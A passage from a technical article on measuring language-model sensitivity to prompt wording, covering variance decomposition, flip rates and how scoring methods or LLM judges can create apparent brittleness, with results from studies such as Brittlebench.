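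Total variance = variance of pᵢ between items + average variance of pᵢⱼ between wordings of the same item + average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

The three terms measure item difficulty, the effect of wording and the effect of chance. For the first item above, the wording term is 0 and the chance term is 0.21. For the second, these values are reversed.

The tester can't observe these probabilities directly, but two runs of every wording are enough to estimate the last two terms. The tester calculates one flip rate between two runs of the same wording and another between single runs of different wordings:

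Chance variance = flip rate between repeats / 2

Wording variance = (flip rate between wordings − flip rate between repeats) / 2

In the four-item example, the flip rate between wordings was 29%. If repeating the same prompt had flipped the answer 20% of the time, the chance variance would be 0.10 and the wording variance only about 0.046, so more than two-thirds of the apparent wording sensitivity would have been chance.

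Chance can account for a large part of the variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated samples from the same model with the same prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs. The figures may well be different for factual questions.

The Feynman test showed that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found the same on reasoning tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that temperature 0 can also hide a model's uncertainty. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the answer will look firm, but a trivial change of wording may reverse it. Testers should therefore use the temperature that users will get.

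Evaluators should also keep the result of every item in every run, not only the total scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways to estimate how much chance moves a score. The first is to run the whole test several times and see how far the totals differ, and the second is to calculate the variance on each item and average it. Both estimate the same quantity, but in a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

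### Why the brittleness share can rise as a model improves

The brittleness share is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both shrink as a model approaches a perfect score. The table compares two invented models on 100 items with four wordings each, and leaves out chance variation for simplicity.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Items right under all four wordings | 60 | 94 |
| Items right under two of the four | 20 | 6 |
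| Items wrong under all four | 20 | 0 |
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 97% |
| Flip rate over all pairs | 13% | 4% |
| Within-item variance | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Total variance | 0.210 | 0.029 |
| Brittleness share | 24% | 52% |

The newer model is better for users. It flips less than a third as often, and its worst-wording accuracy is 94% instead of 60%. But its brittleness share has more than doubled, because it no longer gets any item wrong every time and its few remaining errors all depend on the wording. Romanou and colleagues report the same effect and attribute their high shares on some benchmarks to models answering nearly every item correctly. A brittleness share should always be reported with the mean accuracy and flip rate. It is undefined for a model with a perfect score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

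### Stable averages that hide flips

Many testers check only whether the average score stays the same when they change the wording. This can miss a great deal, because gains and losses cancel out. If "losses" are items that change from right to wrong and "gains" are items that change from wrong to right, then:

Change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / n

Flip rate = (gains + losses) / n

With ten gains and ten losses on 100 items, accuracy doesn't move, but a fifth of the results have changed.

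*On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (2025) named this pattern "prompt multiplicity", meaning that different prompts lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The study reported that more than half of the responses changed on some benchmarks, such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The fuller version, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026), covers 16 models and eight benchmarks. Its main measure is the share of items on which at least two prompts lead the model to choose different options. Ganesh and colleagues call this share "ambiguity", a term from earlier work on predictive models that does not refer to ambiguous questions.

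Accuracy alone can hide differences in how consistently models answer. In a test on Med-HALT that changed only the order of the answer options, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy was 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across orders, but it changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answer on 31.0%.

Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers calculated which option each model gave the highest probability instead of having the models generate answers. But the figures overstate how often answers flipped between correct and incorrect, which is the kind of change the 2025 abstract describes. The formula in the fuller paper also counts changes from one wrong option to another, which must be common when accuracy is only about a third. The models date from 2021 to 2024, and their low accuracy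 suggests that they were often guessing. On TruthfulQA, where the researchers changed the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the largest models of each family changed their answers on only 17% to 23% of the questions.

Ganesh and colleagues also classified a question as stable if two randomly chosen prompts led to the same option at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as expected for a benchmark about popular misconceptions, while Med-HALT had far more unstable answers. A system can catch many unstable answers by rephrasing the question and asking again, but it needs an outside source to detect an error that the model repeats every time.

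Software that tries to detect false answers often misses this second kind. The researchers tested four detection methods on three benchmarks. The average detection scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Letting a model look up documents made its answers more accurate overall, but it also turned some stable errors into unstable ones, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents.

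Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same kind of cancellation in much more recent models. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of each question, without rewording the question itself, and checked whether the answers changed. They ran every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. They switched reasoning off or set it as low as the model allowed.

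For each item i, they calculated the change Δᵢ, which is the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Two measures follow from this:

Instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all items

Worst-tail degradation = average drop in accuracy on the 10% of items with the largest drops

Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect, because accuracy varies by chance from one set of 20 runs to another. The researchers estimated this noise floor by drawing both groups of results from the runs without added text, repeating the draw 1,000 times and averaging. They then subtracted it from the observed values. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the observed worst-tail drop was 30.7 points. Chance alone would have produced a drop of 11.0, so the corrected drop is 19.7. The table gives the corrected results for 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

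| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Drop on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
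| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by about 20 points. Choosing the worst questions after seeing the results always exaggerates the drop, so Zhang and colleagues also used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure the drop. For GPT-4.1 it was 23.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3 to 33.7, so the effect is clearly real, though its size is uncertain.

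The affected questions differed from model to model. Changes on individual MMLU-Pro items had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, although each model's own pattern was fairly consistent between the two halves of its runs. The changes were also unrelated to whether three other language models had judged a question ambiguous or underspecified. A tester therefore can't compile a list of fragile questions with one model and use it to check another.

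Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail drop from 19.7 to 6.4, so models that reason before answering are probably steadier than the table suggests. The experiment doesn't measure how much rewording would change these models' answers, but a tester can measure that with the same formulas by replacing the ten added texts with ten wordings of the question.

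### How many items, wordings and repeats a test needs

With one wording and one run, the standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points with 100 items and 1.6 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

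This calculation leaves out the choice of wording. Messing gives a fuller formula, which for a single model at one temperature comes down to four terms:

Variance of the mean score = I/n + W/V + X/(nV) + C/(nVR)

R is the number of runs per wording. I is the variance between items, W is the variance in the templates' overall effects, X is the variance from templates that suit some items better than others, and C is the variance from chance. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

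The second term doesn't contain n. If one template lowers the model's score on everything, adding items only measures the lowered score more precisely. Messing shows this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The target was the average verdict across three LLM judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that average only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100.

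The table applies the formula to four ways of allocating 1,000 answers, using invented but plausible values (I = 0.14, X = 0.04, C = 0.05). In one column the templates' overall effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and in the other, 5 points.

| Design | Standard error, templates differ by 0.5 points | Standard error, templates differ by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 template, 1 run | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
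| 200 items, 5 templates, 1 run | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 items, 10 templates, 1 run | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 200 items, 1 template, 5 runs | 3.1 points | 5.9 points |

The tester should put all the test runs into items if the templates hardly differ, but using several templates helps more than adding items if the templates differ a lot. With 200 items, repeats are worse than more templates in both columns.

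Messing's experiment on MMLU resembles the first column. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean score. The best plan was to use all 200 available questions first and then add templates. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of using a single template. Asking every question three times with one template gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the best plan.

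The calculation changes when each question has its own paraphrases. There is then no shared template effect, so the second term largely disappears and adding questions also reduces the error from wording. Part of that term remains if all the paraphrases have the same style, for example because one language model wrote them.

Since the best design depends on these variances, Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors that will vary in use. A pilot with 30 items, five templates and two runs of each combination needs only 300 answers and shows roughly which term is largest. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) likewise offers a method for estimating how many wordings a test needs, rather than a fixed number. As a rough guide, the error from the choice of template is the standard deviation between templates divided by the square root of the number of templates.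 If that standard deviation is 5 points, reducing the error to 2 points takes about six templates.

Repeating the same wording adds little precision to the mean, but testers need repeats to tell whether a changed answer is due to the wording or to chance. To estimate how much of the variance comes from wording, two or three runs per wording are enough if there are several hundred questions, because the errors on individual questions average out. A reasonable starting point is 300 questions, five wordings and two runs, or 3,000 answers. Claims about a particular question need many more runs. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 70%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 20 points with five runs and 10 points with 20 runs. Even with 20 runs of each of two wordings, the difference between them has a standard error of about 14 points, so an apparent drop from 80% to 60% could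 easily be chance.

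## Telling the model's sensitivity from errors in the scoring

Every measure in the last section is calculated from a table of answers marked right or wrong, and scoring software sometimes gets these marks wrong. Scoring errors look like sensitivity to wording when their frequency depends on the wording. Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly under each of two templates. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers under one template and 40% under the other, the recorded accuracies are 78% and 48%. The tester sees a 30-point spread, but users would notice no difference. If the software rejected 20% of the correct answers under both templates, both scores would be too low but the spread would be zero.

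### One correct answer, scored in three ways

In one version of the earlier question about the planet with the longest orbit, the options are A (Mercury), B (Earth), C (Jupiter) and D (Neptune), and the template ends with "Response:". The model writes, "A year on Neptune lasts about 165 Earth years, longer than on the other three." A user would accept this as correct.

Some multiple-choice tests score a model without having it write a reply. The software gives the model the prompt, compares the probabilities that the next token is "A", "B", "C" or "D", and records the most probable letter as the model's choice. This can go wrong when the model is about to begin a sentence with the word "A". Suppose option A is Mercury and the correct answer is D. "A" might have a probability of 40% and "D" only 5%, so the software would record Mercury. If the prompt had asked for only a letter, "D" might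 have had a probability of 95%, and the same model would have scored a point.

In string matching, the model writes its reply and a rule then extracts the answer. A rule that looks for "Answer: D" finds no match and records an error. A looser rule that takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D picks up the article "A" and records Mercury again.

An LLM judge compares the full reply with the reference answer, "D, Neptune". A competent judge will say that they match.

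*Look at the Text* (2024) scored small models on MMLU by their first-token probabilities and by their written answers. Google's Gemma-7B got 30.2% by probability, not much better than guessing, and 50.8% by written answers. Mistral-7B's two scores were almost equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities are also more sensitive to prompt format than written answers are. Ganesh and colleagues used option probabilities to count changed answers, so some of those changes might never have appeared in a written reply.

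String matching can fail in even more ways when answers are free text. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 answers to factual questions. Exact matching against the benchmarks' answer lists rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any reply that contained a listed answer cut the false rejections to 19 but let in two wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation.

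### How much sensitivity disappears with better scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues asked whether such errors explain the high wording sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond. The other three require free-text answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short facts).

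The researchers wrote twelve templates for each benchmark with help from GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and reply format. One specified the reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, while others just ended with "Response:". The researchers first scored multiple-choice answers by option probabilities, for the open models only, and NarrativeQA and MATH answers by matching rules. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge written answers.

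The change was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. When option probabilities were used for scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge instead reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

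| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and 3 commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All 7 | No rule available | 0.81 |

MATH is the exception because its matching rules simplify each expression and use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so "1/2" and "0.5" can both earn the point. Scores varied about as little with these rules as with the LLM judge. The problem on the other benchmarks was therefore poor scoring, and an LLM judge is only one way to fix it.

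Using the judge didn't make every ranking stable. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation among the four open models was still only 0.50. It rose to 0.90 with all seven models, but adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest tends to raise a rank correlation without making close comparisons more reliable.

Newer models' better training doesn't explain the result either. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing rigid scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised the average from 37% to 56%.

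Hua and colleagues' check by hand supports a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But only 73% of the questions got the same mark under every template, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues call this high, but on about a quarter of the questions, people judged the model right under some templates and wrong under others. The model answered each question only once per template, so chance may explain some of these changes, but rigid scoring can't. The experiment shows that much of the reported variation in average scores came from scoring errors, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable.

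It also varied only the template around each question and left the question itself unchanged. For SimpleQA, the researchers put sentences such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" in front of it. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model answers "which planet has longest year" as well as the tidier version, and later tests that reword the questions do find drops in accuracy. The researchers didn't reword the judge's prompt either, although they did try a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge. Most results hardly changed, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

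### Rewording the judge's prompt

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often judges change their verdicts when only their instructions change. They gave 25 judges 880 items across four tasks. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or whether it was "accurate", and both versions required a yes or no. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The measure is:

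Agreement lost = agreement between repeats of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings

Anthropic's Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of items when the researchers repeated the prompt and on 79.2% when they reworded it, a drop of 20.6 points. The table gives averages over the judges whose self-agreement was at least 90%.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Agreement lost (points) |
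|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 |

The researchers left out the less consistent judges because a judge that often contradicts itself already has low agreement, which can't fall much further. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence, but it had agreed with itself on just 67% of items, so the small loss doesn't show that it is stable.

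Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A tester who only needs to know whether an answer is right should therefore ask for a yes or no.

The losses on relevance and preference are less certain. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, and after they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than that. They also had no independent check that the paired instructions required the same judgement. Such a check matters because, in the withdrawn version of the paper that this one replaces, one factuality template reversed the meaning of "yes", so judges that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict themselves.

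Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran a smaller test with many more repeats. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The wording test used only ten questions and two prompts, with 20 runs of each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47% even if the 20 cases are treated as independent, which they aren't, because both judges saw the same ten questions. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the phrasing changed. Since Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, the 25% figure probably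 overstates how often verdicts would change on easier comparisons. The test shows that rewording can reverse a judge's majority verdict but gives only a very rough estimate of how often.

Hua and colleagues gave the judge a reference answer, but none of these tasks did. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closer to their method, because some of its judges rated correctness against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. On this task, the average kappa across five wordings of the judge's prompt was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B. Repeating an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, rewording the judge's prompt changed the ranking of the four models being tested in 43.3% of comparisons. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so some of these changes may be due to chance, and the five-point scale probably added to the instability.

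Judges do well on short factual answers when the reference is complete. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with two people on 400 such answers. The judge's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the kappa between the two people was 0.95. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judges agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

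If the reference answer is incomplete, the judge is likely to repeat the reference's mistakes. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that a benchmark's labels counted as wrong but people judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave these 26 average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

An LLM judge can also make more scoring errors than a rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule applied to 500 maths answers wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. An LLM judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The rule's errors included rejecting "0.028672" when the key had the equal fraction 448/15625. For answers with a fixed form, such as numbers, a well-tested rule is the better first choice.

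### Finding out what caused a flip

The tester should save every reply in full, along with each mark and the method that produced it. If the tester then scores the same replies again, any difference between the two sets of marks must come from the scoring, not from variation in the model's replies.

The first check is to score the same replies by two methods, such as a matching rule and an LLM judge. Some recent benchmarks already do part of this. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) applies a strict rule and a looser one to the same outputs. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) applies a rule to its multiple-choice answers, uses a judge only for answers the rule can't parse, and records which method produced each score. Using the judge only as a fallback saves money in routine use, but an audit should run both methods on every reply, because a rule can mistake the article "A" for an option, and that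 reply would then never reach the judge.

Next, a person should read the question, the reference answer and the two replies for a sample of the flips, without seeing the marks. The table shows possible causes of flips on the planet question.

| Reply under wording 1 (marked right) | Reply under wording 2 (marked wrong) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "D" | "A year on Neptune lasts about 165 Earth years, longer than on the other three." | The scoring |
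| "Neptune" | "Jupiter" | The model, through wording or chance |
| "Neptune" | "Mercury", to the question "Which planet takes the longest time to rotate?" | A faulty rewording |
| "Neptune" | "Comparing the four planets by", where the reply stops | The limit on reply length |

The reader should also check some items scored as unchanged, because the scoring may have missed real flips. Suppose a rule records flips on 60 of 300 items, and the reader finds that the model's answer really changed on 21 of those 60. The reader then checks 60 of the other 240 items and finds one missed flip, which suggests about four among the 240. The estimated flip rate is then 25 out of 300, or about 8%, instead of the recorded 20%. The estimate of missed flips is rough because it rests on a single case.

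Whether a badly formatted reply counts as an error depends on who or what receives it. A person will understand the sentence about Neptune, but a program that expects a single letter may fail. A tester working on such a program should keep the strict score and report formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

The last check is to reword the judge's prompt and run each version twice on the saved replies. The repeats are needed because verdicts can change even when the judge's prompt doesn't. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Running the judge again changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. New instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9%, so repetition alone could account for most of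 those changes.

Small random errors by the judge can also look like flips by the model. If the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it will record a flip on a pair of equally correct replies with this probability:

False flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

If scoring errors are independent and affect 3% of answers, nearly 6% of the pairs in which the model's answers are both right or both wrong will be wrongly counted as flips. A measured flip rate of 6% would then be no evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

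The tester can now calculate the model's flip rate under each version of the judge's prompt. If one version gives 8% and the other 9%, the wording of the judge's prompt hardly matters, and reading the replies will show whether the flips are real. If they give 8% and 20%, a person needs to read the replies that the two versions score differently before the tester attributes either rate to the model.

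## How sensitive recent models are to rewording

Good paraphrases barely change the average scores of most recent models, but typing errors and stray characters can lower them by several points. The fullest evidence comes from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues revised in October 2026. On its multiple-choice tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points under the most damaging word-level error and 0.38 under the most damaging kind of paraphrase. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 9.32 and 5.66 points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so even these figures describe models that are at least a year old.

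### What Brittlebench changed

The researchers made fifteen kinds of change and sorted them into four families. The examples in the table are invented and use the question about Neptune.

| Family | Kinds of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level errors | Typing errors, deleted short words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words | "Wh ich planet takes the long est time to orbit the Sun?" |
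| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt | """""Which planet takes the longest time to orbit the Sun?""""" |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional appeal, or a paraphrase that explains the question | "You are an astronomer. Which planet takes the longest time to orbit the Sun?" |
| Paraphrase | Synonyms, different grammar, or a free rewrite | "Which planet needs the longest time to circle the Sun?" |

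They applied these changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Besides the two commercial models, the researchers tested three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and three of Meta's Llama models. A smaller test of models from Google, Mistral and Microsoft gave broadly similar results.

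Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the 2,400 altered questions described earlier kept the information needed to answer them. Those questions covered only typing errors and deleted, merged or split words. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three experts rated their similarity to the originals from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is reassuring, although rating similarity is a looser check than having someone answer the new question.

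### Results by kind of change

The table shows how far average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks fell under the most damaging change in each family. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model (release) | Word-level errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
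| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B (April 2025) | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

The first column probably overstates the harm that ordinary typing does. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, which few people would type. It lost 4.28 points to typing errors, but the software gave every word a 50% chance of getting one. That is twice the rate of NoiseQA's rule, which already made far more errors than people did. For two of the open models, accuracy mostly fell as Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors, so a realistic number should do less damage.

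Padding mainly hurts the open models. Quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 22%. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the character that separates worked examples. Users rarely make such changes, but software that assembles prompts can easily do so, so developers should check for stray characters before blaming the user's wording.

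Seven of the eight models lost no more than 1.2 points on paraphrased questions, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored higher on them than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. This fits Jang and colleagues' tests, where human rewordings were harder than machine-made ones. The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, paraphrases lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by up to 4.25 points instead of raising it.

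Deliberately awkward paraphrases do far more harm. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues found that 8% of GPT-5's right answers became wrong under one such paraphrase, and 18% became wrong under at least one of five. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, the figures were 50% and 65%. These figures count only right answers that became wrong, whereas the drops in the table also subtract wrong answers that became right.

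GPT-5 is the exception in the paraphrase column, and its results are hard to interpret. All twelve changes other than padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Adding spaces around punctuation marks lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude, yet adding five spaces at each end of the prompt raised it slightly. Because such different changes led to similar losses, the cause could be a difference in how or when the researchers ran the original and altered questions. They ran each version only once, so this can't be checked. They also set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, and it may well do better with more.

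The gap between the two commercial models is also uncertain because GPT-5's drop on paraphrased questions depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points, compared with 0.0 to 1.5 for Claude's.

The study's main result is that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in correctness. This brittleness share, defined earlier, is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It covers all fifteen changes, so typing errors and padding contribute much of it. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would automatically raise it. The share is useful for comparing models within Brittlebench, but it doesn't measure how much a user's choice of words matters.

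### Code, maths and step-by-step reasoning

The drops were much larger on HumanEval. Word-level errors cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models may have understood the task, but they copied the damaged words into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run.

In Brittlebench, padding cut Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but the starting score looks too low. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 94.2% for the model on a sample of GSM8K questions. Brittlebench's scoring probably missed many correct answers, and padding may have made it miss more. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding and gained 11.8 points from added text, which also suggests that the prompt affected how the model laid out its answers as well as how it solved the problems.

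Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it only slightly less sensitive to typing errors, deleted short words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). They also seem to have made the reasoning worse, as a GPT-5 judge rated it about two points lower out of 100.

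Both starting accuracies are far above the 78.64% that Claude scored on the unaltered questions in the main test. One reason may be that the two analyses weight the benchmarks differently. Another is that the reasoning analysis left out every question where software couldn't find an answer in the reply. In the main test, the software looks for a letter inside a required tag, although the instructions allow the model to reason before giving it. If the main scores count unreadable replies as wrong, part of Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from failing to follow the answer format. This would be a milder case of the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described.

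### Synonyms and grammar

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, measured the effects of word choice and grammar separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B make two new versions of each test, one with words replaced by synonyms and the other with sentences rearranged, for example by changing active to passive. They then gave the original and new versions to 23 models at temperature 0. The table shows the average drops.

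| Benchmark | Measure | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | Word overlap with the reference, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases) | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms substantially lowered MMLU scores even for the strongest models in the study. GPT-5-mini (August 2025) fell 9.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) 8.8 and Qwen3-235B (July 2025) 9.4. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

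The researchers' own example gives another explanation. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and a synonym for a name usually isn't a name for the same thing, so a psychology student might hesitate too. The researchers had told Llama to keep technical terms, but it didn't here, and they describe no human check of the results.

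SQuAD is a fairer comparison because the researchers told Llama to leave the answer text in the passage unchanged. There, synonyms lowered scores by only 0.66 points more than grammar changes did. Both studies also tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its score fell 9.3 points on MMLU with synonyms it wrote itself, but only 0.83 points on Brittlebench's six tests with synonyms from GPT-4o. The tests differ, but such a large gap for the same model suggests that the quality of the rewording matters more than the kind.

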